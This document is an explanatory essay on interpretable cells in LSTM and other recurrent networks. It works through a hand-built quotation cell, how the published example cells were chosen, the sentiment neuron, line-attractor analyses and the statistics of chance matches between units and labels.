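# Interpretable cells in recurrent networks: how they were picked, how common they are, and whether untrained networks have them too

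## Recurrent networks, their cells and the activation heatmap

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. An interpretable cell is a single number in the network that rises and falls with some property of the text that a person can name, such as whether the current character is inside quotation marks. Interest in such cells dates largely from *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015), which coloured passages of text by the activity of single cells and showed a few that seemed to follow quotations, brackets and the length of a line. How much a few such pictures reveal about the network is disputed, and the answer depends on details of how the cells work and how the pictures are made.

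### Predicting the next character

Most of the networks discussed here were trained on one task, predicting the next character from the text so far. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains the task with the word *hello* and the four-letter alphabet h, e, l and o. The network receives each letter as a list of four numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 elsewhere. It combines this list with its current state to get a new state, from which it computes four scores, one for each letter that might come next. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns the scores into probabilities.

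In Karpathy's example, the untrained network has just received the *h* and gives scores of 1.0 for *h*, 2.2 for *e*, −3.0 for *l* and 4.1 for *o*. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 84% for *o* and 13% for *e*, the correct next letter. Training changes every weight by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the correct letter's score, so the 2.2 might become 2.3, and repeats this many times.

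The same word shows why a state is necessary. After the first *l* the right answer is another *l*; after the second it is *o*. The input is identical in the two cases, so only something carried over from earlier steps can separate them. In the simplest recurrent network that something is a vector *h*, with the update

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, the two *W*s are tables of weights that stay the same at every step, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

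Real training texts are longer, but the task is the same. Karpathy and colleagues used two, one of which was *War and Peace*, with about 3.3 million characters, 87 of them distinct. The network isn't explicitly trained to follow quotations, so if a cell comes to follow them, it does so because that helped predict the next character.

### A memory with gates

The simple network recomputes its whole state at every step, which makes it hard to keep a value intact for long, and harder still to train the network to do so. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) designed a network to address this problem. Each of its memory cells has a connection to itself with a fixed weight of 1.0, so a value stays the same unless something changes it. They argued that an ordinary incoming weight would cause trouble because the same weight would have to store some inputs and shut out others.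 They therefore added gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, recomputed at every step, that multiplies whatever passes through it.

This first design had an input gate and an output gate but no way to empty a cell, and on an unbroken stream of input the stored values could grow without limit. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added a forget gate that lets a cell reset itself. With that addition the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, took the form that nearly all the later work on interpretable cells examines. For a single cell, the update is

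$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here *g* is the candidate, a value between −1 and 1 that may be stored in the cell. The input gate *i* sets how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate *f* sets how much of the old value is kept. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the forget gate as keeping the memory or flushing it, but the gate can also keep part of it. The output gate *o* sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives. For each of these four values, the network takes a weighted sum of the current input and the previous *h* and adds a constant (the bias). It then passes the total through tanh for the candidate and through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the gates. The sigmoid is close to 1 for large positive totals and close to 0 for large negative ones.

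An LSTM has two states. The cell state *c* stores information, and its values can grow well beyond 1. The hidden state *h* is the part of the store that the output gate lets through, and only *h* feeds the predictions, the layer above and the gates at the next step. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes how a cell could ideally carry the information that a sentence has a singular subject. The forget gate stays at 1 from the noun to the verb, and the output gate opens just before the verb is due. Until then, *c* would hold steady while *h* sat at zero, so a heatmap of *c* would look very different from a heatmap of *h*. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), a paper on a tool for viewing such values, found cell states easier to work with than hidden states.

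From here on, a unit is one coordinate of any network's state, and a cell is a unit of an LSTM's memory vector *c*.

### A quotation cell built by hand

Karpathy and colleagues remark that writing down weights for a cell that tracks quotations is "a simple exercise", and leave it to the reader. The exercise is worth doing because it gives us a cell we fully understand. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) describe a method we can use in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, where they construct an LSTM that counts. They set nearly every weight to zero and make the rest so large that the gates are almost exactly 0 or 1. They used 127 for the large weights, but 10 is enough here.

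There is one complication. In plain typed text the opening and closing marks are the same character, so the cell has to switch on at a mark if it was off and switch off if it was on. It can do this by way of its own previous hidden state. Let *q* be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and set

$$i_t = \sigma(-10 + 20q - 40h_{t-1}), \quad f_t = \sigma(10 - 20q), \quad g_t = \tanh(10), \quad o_t = \sigma(10)$$

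Since σ(10) is 0.99995 and σ(−10) is 0.00005, the candidate is always about 1, the output gate is always open, and the forget gate is open except at a quotation mark, where it shuts and wipes the cell. All the interest is in the input gate. Take the string `Say "no" now`. The letters of *Say* leave the cell at 0, and from the first space onward the values, rounded to two places, are these:

| Character | Previous *h* | Input gate *i* | Forget gate *f* | Cell state *c* | Hidden state *h* |
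|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| " | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| n | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| o | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| " | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| space | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| n | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the opening mark, the total inside the input gate is −10 + 20 − 0 = 10, so the gate opens and the candidate enters the cell. At the closing mark, the previous *h* is 0.76 and the total is −10 + 20 − 30.5 = −20.5, so the input gate stays shut while the forget gate empties the cell. The letter *n* appears twice in the table with identical input but different values, because the values also depend on the cell's memory.

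The cell becomes useful once the output layer uses it. With a weight of 3 from the cell to the quotation mark's score, the cell would add about 2.3 to that score inside a quotation, multiplying the odds that a quotation mark comes next by about ten.

Small differences in how firmly the gates close greatly change how long the cell retains its value. With the forget gate at 0.99995, the cell still holds 0.99 after 230 characters, about the length of the quotation in Karpathy and colleagues' printed example. With the forget gate at 0.9, it would hold only 0.12 after 20 characters. That is too little to keep the input gate shut at the closing quotation mark, which would therefore switch the cell on again.

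Even with perfect gates, this cell computes whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd, which matches being inside a quotation when every opening mark has its own closing mark. When a speech in a novel runs over several paragraphs, printers put an opening mark at the start of each paragraph but a closing mark only at the end of the speech, so the cell would switch off at the second paragraph while the character is still talking. This is clear from the weights of a hand-built cell, but a researcher studying a trained cell usually starts from a picture of its activations.

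### From values to a coloured page

An activation heatmap is a passage of text in which each character (or word) is coloured according to one unit's value at that point. To make one, a researcher runs the passage through the network, records the unit's value at every step, and converts each value to a colour. Karpathy and colleagues coloured by tanh(*c*), from red at −1 to blue at +1. On that scale, `Say "no" now` is a fairly strong blue (0.76) on the opening mark and the word *no*, and the neutral middle colour everywhere else, including on the closing mark, because the cell has already returned to zero by then. In the blog post, Karpathy coloured by the hidden state instead, with green for high values and blue for low ones, so blue has the opposite meaning there.

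Carter, Ha and colleagues (2016) note in *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* that the sign of a cell state is arbitrary. Reversing it along with the weights that go with it leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so whether a quotation appears red or blue in the heatmap has no significance. Colouring cells by tanh(*c*) also hides differences between large values. For example, Lan and colleagues built a network by hand that processes a run of *a*'s followed by an equal run of *b*'s, and one of its cells holds the number of *a*'s still without a partner. If that cell were coloured by tanh(*c*), a count of 3 (0.995) would already be indistinguishable from a count of 20, and a perfect counter would look like an on-off switch.

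The choice of passage also matters. In `Say "no" now`, the picture fits both "inside quotation marks" and "on for three characters after a quotation mark". A longer quotation would separate the two labels, but some differences appear only in much longer strings. Lan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the counting task in the ordinary way, in 3,360 configurations, on strings with at most 21 *a*'s. The best of these networks had a memory value that rose and fell much like a counter, and it handled every string correctly up to 72 *a*'s. At 73 it began to accept strings that were one *b* short. Someone who tested it only up to 50 *a*'s would have seen no errors to cast doubt on the label "counter".

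A heatmap of this kind shows one unit and leaves out all the others. Carter and colleagues, whose network for generating handwriting has 500 cells, suspected that cells work in tandem, so that a single cell may be less informative than a group. They drew all 500 at once, one row per cell. Strobelt and colleagues criticise that type of display because it works badly for large numbers of units, people read values poorly from hue, and viewers tend to compare neighbouring rows even though the order of the units means nothing. A passage coloured by a single unit's activation is much easier to take in.

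### Terms for the argument

A *clean unit* is one whose activity closely follows a single describable property of the input. "Closely" needs a criterion, such as requiring the unit's activity to be above 0.5 on at least 95% of the characters inside quotations and below 0.5 on at least 95% of those outside. The handmade cell would meet this criterion on any ordinary text. Each study sets its own criterion, and more units meet a looser one.

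The *base rate* is the share of all units in a network that are clean under the stated criterion. If 20 of 500 units pass, the base rate is 4%. *Cherry-picking* means reporting the best-looking examples without saying how many the researcher looked at. A reader shown four striking heatmaps can't tell from the heatmaps alone whether they were four of the first five the researcher opened or the best four of 500.

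An *untrained baseline* is the same analysis run on a network of the same design with random weights. Karpathy and colleagues started every weight at a random value between −0.08 and 0.08, so the baseline for their heatmaps would be heatmaps from a network with those starting weights, before any training. If some of its units also seemed to follow quotations, training could not have caused that.

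Besides looking at a unit's activity, researchers can use probes and ablation. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the network's activity. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a probe for German text, which should be highly accurate if the network represents whether a text is in German. A probe may combine hundreds of units, so it can succeed even when no single unit tracks the property cleanly. *Ablation* means setting a unit to zero, or to some other fixed value, and checking what the network then gets wrong, which a heatmap cannot show. Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of their network's 1,300 units in turn. On sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the network has to rate *greet* as more likely than *greets*, its accuracy was 92.0% with all units working and 48.0% with unit 776 set to zero.

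Networks of this period were small by present standards but still had far too many cells to look through casually. The one that Karpathy trained on Shakespeare had three layers of 512 units, 1,536 in all, and a published figure has room for perhaps half a dozen. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that intuitions built on individual examples and single neurons can produce "illusory progress", though they still recommend using such intuitions to form hypotheses to test. What can a reader conclude about a network from pictures of a few cells that someone chose from hundreds or thousands?

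## The case for reporting a few clear cells

A few pictures are enough to show that a certain kind of cell exists, and in 2015 that was an open question. The hand-built quotation cell proves that an LSTM can track quotations if someone sets its weights, but as Karpathy and colleagues noted, training might never find such weights. Training makes small corrections based on an error signal that reaches back only a limited distance, so it could miss a solution that is easy to write down. Earlier researchers had carefully studied the LSTM's memory on toy problems, but as far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had yet shown such a cell in a network trained on real data.

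Their claim was that at least some cells in trained networks keep track of things like quotations. One real example is enough to prove it, however rare such cells are. If 699 cells out of 700 can't be interpreted and the last one tracks quotations, then training can produce a cell that tracks quotations.

### The networks and their cells

Karpathy and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have fewer gates than LSTMs and no separate memory vector. The networks had one to three layers and came in four sizes, from about 50,000 weights to about 1.3 million. They were trained separately on *War and Peace* and on 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Unlike the novel, which has almost no markup, the code is full of brackets, comments and indentation.

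The heatmaps come from the best LSTM for each text. In the *War and Peace* network, one cell's value starts high on each line and falls slowly until the line ends, and another cell switches on inside quotations. In the Linux network, one cell is on inside the parentheses that follow `if`, another is on inside comments and quoted strings, and a third has a value that grows with the depth of indentation. *Lecture 7* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides for a Stanford course, still presents five of these examples under the heading "Searching for interpretable cells".

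### A quotation longer than the training window

The quotation cell's heatmap is the most persuasive, because it shows the cell staying on for about 230 characters, and the network was never directly trained to retain information for that long.

*Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (Thomas, 2025) explains the training procedure, truncated backpropagation through time. The network reads 100 characters, and the training program works out how much each weight contributed to the errors in that stretch and adjusts the weights. The network keeps its state, including any stored values, when it reads the next 100 characters. But the program discards the record of how that state was computed, so it can't trace an error back to an earlier stretch. If the network fails to predict a closing quotation mark 230 characters after the opening one, that error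 produces no correction for the step at which the network should have stored the opening mark.

Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then carry over to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. A forget gate that stays nearly open at the 60th character of a quotation will probably do the same at the 160th, if the values it depends on haven't changed much. But the gate must average about 0.997 for the cell to keep even half its value over 230 steps with nothing added.

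Another result in the same paper loosely fits this account. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM during training with small networks that see only the last few characters. The LSTM's predictions first resembled those of a network that sees one character, then those of networks that see two, three and four. So the LSTM learned short patterns before longer ones, but the comparison stops at four characters, far short of 100.

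They also measured every gate in the network, so selection is not a concern, and found several cells whose forget gate was above 0.9 almost all the time. They call these cells nearly perfect integrators, meaning they add up their inputs and lose almost nothing. A threshold of 0.9 is too low to show this, because with a forget gate of 0.9 even the hand-built cell would soon lose track of a quotation.

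The long quotation rules out some other descriptions of the cell, such as "on for twenty characters after a quotation mark", but it is only one quotation. Karpathy and colleagues write that the cells track long quotations and comments "reliably", but give no figure for how often they do.

### Closing braces and line ends

As a second line of evidence, Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM's predictions with those of a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character by counting which characters followed the previous 20 in the training text. When those 20 characters are rare or new, it uses a shorter sequence. The 20-gram model can't use a bracket that opened 60 characters ago, so where the LSTM does better on distant brackets, it must be carrying information across more than 20 characters.

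On unseen text from *War and Peace*, the best LSTM had an average loss of 1.082, compared with 1.195 for the 20-gram model. On the Linux code, the losses were 0.840 and 0.889. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct character, so the LSTM typically gave that character a probability of about 0.34 on the novel and 0.43 on the code, compared with 0.30 and 0.41 for the 20-gram model.

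These overall figures are of little use for judging long memory. On the novel, a model that used only seven characters did as well as the 20-gram model (1.194), so the other thirteen characters didn't help the 20-gram model. Some of the LSTM's lead may therefore come from making better use of nearby text. Karpathy and colleagues call the overall comparison "weak evidence", partly because the method they used to handle rare strings was designed for words.

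"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" presents the results for particular characters as strong evidence, and the closing brace is the best example. In the Linux code, a closing brace ends a block that may have opened hundreds of characters earlier. When the two braces were at most 20 characters apart, the LSTM predicted the closing brace only slightly better than the 20-gram model did. At greater distances, the probability the 20-gram model gave the closing brace stayed roughly flat, at the level of a guess made without seeing the opening brace. The LSTM did much better at distances up to about 60 characters, after which its advantage slowly shrank.

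In *War and Peace*, the LSTM's largest lead was on the carriage return, which ends a line and occurs about every 70 characters. The space came second and the quotation mark third in the ranking that Karpathy and colleagues printed. The ranking also includes characters with no obvious need for a long memory, such as the digits 7 and 8, so a character's place on the list doesn't by itself show long-range tracking.

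The heatmaps show a cell whose value falls steadily along each line, and the predictions show that the network is unusually good at anticipating where lines end. These findings support each other, but they don't establish that the network uses this cell to predict line ends. Karpathy and colleagues remark that the line-length cell "seems particularly well-tuned" for this task, but they did not set it to zero to see whether the predictions got worse. The network could be relying on other cells that carry the same information.

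### How the cells were chosen

Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells as "discovered" in their best networks. They don't say how many cells they looked at, what counted as interpretable, or how they searched. *RNNs & LSTMs*, a set of notes on a winter 2016 Stanford lecture, adds that someone went through the cells by hand, that most looked random, and that about 5% showed something interesting.

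Even the number of cells in the networks is uncertain. The paper gives cell counts only for LSTMs with one layer, and describes the deeper ones as having about the same number of weights. Working back from 1.3 million weights, the three-layer *War and Peace* network would have had around 240 cells per layer, or a little over 700 in all. That is an estimate of how many cells there were to look at. How many the researchers did look at can't be recovered. (The lecture notes mention 21,000 cells, which is probably a slip: a three-layer LSTM with 10 million weights, the size Karpathy gives for his largest Linux networks, would have about 2,100.)

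Karpathy was more open about selection in his blog post of May 2015. He says his display of a network trained on Wikipedia is coloured by "a randomly chosen neuron", but then describes the four examples as ones he "found and thought were interesting or interpretable (many also aren't)", so he didn't pick them at random. One of the four units is active inside web addresses. Another is active inside the double square brackets that mark a Wikipedia link, and switches on only after the second bracket. Karpathy guesses that a different neuron counts the brackets, but doesn't show one. The third changes steadily from the start of a link to its end, and the fourth switches off sharply after the first *w* of *www*. He calls many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is large and much of its information is spread over many units.

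The blog post is also the source of the best-known number in this subject. Karpathy writes that a large portion of cells do nothing interpretable, while "about 5%" have learned "quite interesting and interpretible algorithms". In his 1,536-cell Shakespeare network, 5% would be about 77 cells. But he doesn't say which network he means, what a cell had to do to count, or whether anyone else judged the same cells, so the figure is best read as one experienced viewer's impression. Another viewer could easily arrive at a different number. *Visualising LSTM Activations in Keras*, published in Towards Data Science, describes a hobby project whose author looked at all 512 cells of a network and noticed three with a pattern, one of them for quotations.

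Karpathy's blog post also shows a cell that nobody can interpret and presents it as typical of the majority, according to *LSTM Practical Intuition*, a walkthrough of the post's coloured panels by the training site SuperDataScience. Readers of the post therefore learn that clear cells are the exception, which they wouldn't learn from four striking pictures alone.

If the claim is only that such cells exist, the base rate doesn't matter. The size of the search still can, because the example has to be genuine, and searching more cells makes an accidental match more likely. Suppose a cell with no real connection to quotations had one chance in a thousand of matching the quotation marks in a particular passage by accident. Among 700 such cells, if they behaved independently, the chance of at least one accidental match would be 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. If the chance for each cell were one in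 a million, the chance of at least one match would be about 0.07%.

A cell is less likely to match a pattern by chance across a long passage with several quotations, but the risk rises if the researcher chooses the label after seeing the picture, since a cell that fails to match the quotations might still match the brackets or the line ends. The simplest safeguard is to choose the cell on one passage and check it on another, because the number of cells searched then no longer matters. Karpathy and colleagues report no such check. Their 230-character example is hard to attribute to chance, but that is a judgement about a picture, and nobody has estimated the probability.

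### The sentiment neuron

Two years later, researchers at OpenAI found a striking cell without browsing through heatmaps. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. The network was a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units. In this variant of the LSTM, the current input also changes how the network uses its previous hidden state. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

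They then tested whether the network's state was useful for telling positive reviews from negative ones. They ran each review through the network and took the 4,096 cell values at the end, each passed through tanh. On these values they trained a simple classifier, in other words a probe, using reviews that people had already marked as positive or negative. The classifier gives each unit a weight and adds up the weighted values. Its training minimises

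$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $x_i$ is the list of cell values for review *i*, $y_i$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, $w_j$ is the weight on unit *j*, and *b* is a constant. The first sum is large when the classifier gets reviews wrong. The second, known as an L1 penalty, charges for every weight in proportion to its size, at a rate set by λ. If a unit's contribution reduces the first sum by less than the charge, its best weight is exactly zero. Most units drop out, and those that remain are the ones the classifier can't cheaply do without.

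OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one stood out for how much it contributed. Radford and colleagues tested this unit on IMDB film reviews by setting one cut-off value and calling every review on one side of it positive. This classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units and 91.87% for a strong earlier system trained on labelled examples.

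This is clearly better evidence that a clean unit exists than the heatmaps of 2015. The researchers chose the property in advance, so they couldn't fit a label to whatever pattern turned up. They searched every unit and reported a number measured on thousands of reviews. They also showed heatmaps of six reviews and disclosed that they had drawn these at random from 100 "high contrast" ones, a set that favours clear pictures. The finding also held up in a retrained copy of the model, described in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, which again had one strongly predictive unit but with the opposite sign.

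Radford and colleagues also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text. The reviews were mostly favourable when the value was 1 and mostly unfavourable when it was −1, though some of the negative ones still contained praise. This shows that the unit can influence what the network writes, which a heatmap can't show.

They conclude that almost all of the network's information about sentiment is in this one unit. The accuracies don't quite establish that, because adding the other 4,095 units to the classifier would also improve it very little if they held the same information in a more scattered form. Telling the two possibilities apart requires removing the unit and measuring what remains, as later tests did.

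The result also strengthened the case for reporting single cells, because Radford and colleagues describe their unit as "a scaled up example" of what Karpathy and colleagues had found. They suggest that LSTMs in particular might have such units because each gate acts on one coordinate of the memory. A single gate can keep or erase a property stored in one coordinate, but 200 gates would need to act together to do the same for a property spread over 200 coordinates. If that is right, individual cells are a natural place to look, and finding a clean one is not just luck. Radford and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and say that why the unit appeared is an open question.

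### Where the existence argument stops

A claim that some interpretable cells exist can easily grow into a broader claim. Karpathy and colleagues state theirs carefully in the body of the paper, but in the conclusion they write that the networks learn "powerful, and often interpretable" long-range interactions. "Often" is a claim about frequency, and a handful of examples from an unknown number of cells can't support it. OpenAI studied one network and came to believe that the phenomenon is a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step. SuperDataScience presents the same few cells as an explanation of how LSTMs work internally.

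In the blog post, Karpathy makes the stronger claim that one cell gradually became a quotation detector during training because this helped the network with its task. Supporting this would require observing the cell before and during training and showing that the network's predictions get worse without it. The post shows text that a network generated at successive stages of training, with quotation marks appearing by the 300th round of corrections, but it doesn't show how any cell changed.

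The 2015 paper itself gives the strongest reason not to read the clear cells as an account of the whole network. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever the LSTM gave the correct character a probability below one half. On about 330,000 characters of *War and Peace*, the best of their smallest class of LSTM made 184,000 errors, and their best LSTM overall, with 26 times as many weights, made 140,000. A simple counting model that used no more than the last nine characters could also have avoided about 36,000 of the 44,000 errors that the larger network avoided. The extra weights therefore mostly improved prediction from nearby text. The cells in the heatmaps were chosen for tracking quotations and line lengths over long distances, so they show little about how the network made that improvement.

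## The case that chosen cells misrepresent the network

Critics of single-cell pictures mostly accept that interpretable cells exist. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, agree that some units seem to encode meaningful properties. But they argue that most units have no clear interpretation, so focusing only on the ones that do may mislead researchers about how the network works. They plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 words of a review, and the individual lines look inscrutable.

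Leavitt and Morcos, who cite the 2015 heatmaps among their examples, write that a reader who sees a picture of a neuron may assume that the picture is typical of how the neuron behaves, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of what the network does, and that the neuron is typical of the network. They also warn that inspecting pictures can act as "a Rorschach test for a researcher".

They rate "such neurons exist" as a weak hypothesis, partly because it has no baseline. A large network may contain some selective neurons by chance, so finding a few means little unless the researcher knows how many to expect. They make an exception when there was strong earlier evidence that the thing did not exist. In 2015 there were reasons to doubt that training could produce a quotation cell, but no strong evidence against it, so the exception only partly covers the first published examples.

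Much of this scepticism rests on an experiment with image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{rest}$ is its average on the other classes. They then set units to zero and measured the damage. If the selective units mattered most, selectivity and damage would rise together. In a network for handwritten digits the rank correlation between them was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers.

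*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replies that removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a single class while barely changing overall accuracy. The same could be true of a quotation cell, since quotation marks are a small share of all characters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn such units at all. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training, the networks worked about as well without most of it. But Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, and a quotation is closer to a feature.

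### A sentiment network explained by a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also offer an alternative explanation, based on the network's whole state. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and another gated design to classify reviews as positive or negative, using datasets of 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. They analysed the best-performing network for each of the 12 combinations of network type and dataset, and printed results for all 12, including the less tidy ones.

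The state of a network with 512 units is a point in 512-dimensional space that moves as the network reads. The researchers recorded the states of the Yelp LSTM on 1,000 test reviews and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the points spread out most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. When an untrained LSTM read the same reviews, the points spread over many more directions.

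Next they looked for states at which the network would rest if it received no input. If *F* is the network's update and *N* the number of units, such a state makes

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

almost zero. They found about 500 of these states for each architecture. The states lay close to a line, and the line pointed in the direction that the output layer uses to score a review. Words like "amazing" push the state towards one end and words like "horrible" push it towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. The network's verdict depends on where the state ends up. This arrangement is a line attractor: the state settles onto the line and then stays roughly where it is until another informative word arrives.

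To measure how long a push lasts, they approximated the network near each resting state by a linear system. In a linear system, a displacement along a given direction shrinks by a constant factor λ at each step, so it fades with a time constant of

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has 175 words, so by the end of one, the first word's effect on the network's state would keep about 84% of its size along the slowest direction but only 17% along the next two.

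On this account, a single unit could look meaningful and still be a small part of the mechanism. Each unit's value is one coordinate of the state, so most units change when the state moves along the line. If this movement changed all 512 units equally, each would account for 1/512 of the squared distance moved, or about 0.2%. A researcher who coloured the text of a favourable review by one unit's value could see the value rise and call the unit a sentiment cell. If the line instead ran along a single coordinate, the network would have something like the sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues found.

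The linear approximation was off by about 10% for a single step, and the errors built up, so it classified whole reviews much worse than the real network did. Adding up positive and negative words also doesn't explain how a network could handle "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect an undiscovered mechanism for such phrases, because the gated networks beat a classifier that ignores word order by a few percentage points. Their accuracy figures support this only for Yelp, where the LSTM scored 95.05% and the classifier 93.37%. On IMDB the classifier scored higher, with 88.53% to the LSTM's 86.93%, and on the short sentences the LSTM led by only 0.35 points.

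The task also makes a simple result more likely. These networks had to produce one judgement per review, which they can store as a position on a line. A network that predicts the next character has to track quotations, brackets and line position at once, so its state probably needs more directions. The sentiment experiment can't show whether those directions align with single cells.

### Matches that arise by chance

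Choosing the best cells can also select cells that are unrelated to their labels. Suppose a researcher compares 512 units with 20 candidate labels, making 10,240 pairs, and no unit is related to any label. Over *N* independent positions in the text, the correlation for each pair would scatter around zero with a standard error of about 1/√*N*. Each correlation has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of being more than 4 standard errors from zero. With 10,240 pairs, the chance that at least one is that far from zero is about 48%, so the largest correlation is typically about 4 standard errors.

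On a short passage worth 50 independent positions, the largest chance correlation among the 10,240 pairs is about 0.5, which could look impressive. The formula gives 0.57, but it overestimates slightly for small samples. If the researcher had chosen one unit and one label in advance, a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction would occur by chance only 5% of the time. On 10,000 independent positions, the largest chance correlation among the same pairs is about 0.04.

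The pairs wouldn't really be independent, because units in a network often have activations that rise and fall together. This matters much less than the length of the text. The largest correlation grows slowly with the number of pairs, from about 3.4 standard errors for 1,000 independent pairs to about 5 for a million.

But length in characters is a poor guide to the number of independent positions. If one character is inside a quotation, the next one almost certainly is too, and a cell with a nearly open forget gate also changes slowly. A hundred characters inside one quotation are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give a formula from 1935 for the effective number of positions:

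$$N_{eff} = N\,\frac{1 - r_1 r_2}{1 + r_1 r_2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of each series with itself one step later. The formula assumes that the two series are unrelated and that each one's correlation with itself fades at a constant rate.

A label that switches on or off at random about once every 100 characters has a correlation of 0.98 between one character and the next. If the unit changes equally slowly, 2,500 characters are equivalent to only about 50 independent positions, and a 500-character heatmap to about ten. If the unit and the label are each on or off by coin toss at those ten positions, an unrelated unit would match the label perfectly, or be its exact opposite, with probability 2/1,024. Among 10,240 unit-label pairs, about 20 would do so.

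Researchers can find many false connections if they treat successive measurements as independent. Afyouni and colleagues compared activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain, where there should be no real connection. When they used a test that assumed independence, about 35% of the regions came out as significant, though chance should produce about 5%. After they corrected for the slow changes in each series, the figure was 2.6%.

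Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* that shuffling the characters makes chance matches look rarer than they are, because it destroys the slow changes. Their test slides one series along the other instead. For a quotation cell, a researcher would trim *r* characters from each end of the cell's record, compare the rest with the quotation labels at every shift from −*r* to *r*, and count the alignments that fit at least as well as the unshifted one. This count, *B*, includes the unshifted alignment itself. If the cell and the labels are unrelated, *B*/(*r* + 1) is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, provided that the statistical properties of the shifted series don't change along the text. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) gives the same rule and applies it to categories, the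 usual form of text labels.

The simplest way to correct this test for 10,240 pairs is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of pairs. Then *r* would have to be about 205,000, which requires more than 400,000 characters of text, but the *War and Peace* test set that Karpathy and colleagues used has only about 300,000. Testing one already chosen cell on a second passage would need far less text.

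### What a longer text cannot fix

Testing on more text removes chance matches but not confounds, in which a unit follows something that tends to occur with the label. One common confound is the current character. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBase*, plotted four of the 500 units of an LSTM trained to complete database queries. On the start of one query, one unit seemed to dip at spaces and another seemed to be active within the words `FROM` and `table`. They call these "simply guesses on a small string". Their program scores every unit against every hypothesis on a whole test set, which replaces picking by eye but increases the number of comparisons.

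Even a large test set can support the wrong label. For example, a hypothetical unit is on for letters and spaces and off for symbols such as brackets and semicolons. Comments in computer code contain fewer symbols than the code around them, so this unit might be on for 90% of the characters inside comments and 70% of those outside. The unit has no memory of whether a comment has started, but if comments make up a quarter of the text, its correlation with "inside a comment" is 0.20. On 10,000 independent positions, that is 20 standard errors from zero, far more than chance could explain even among 10,240 pairs.

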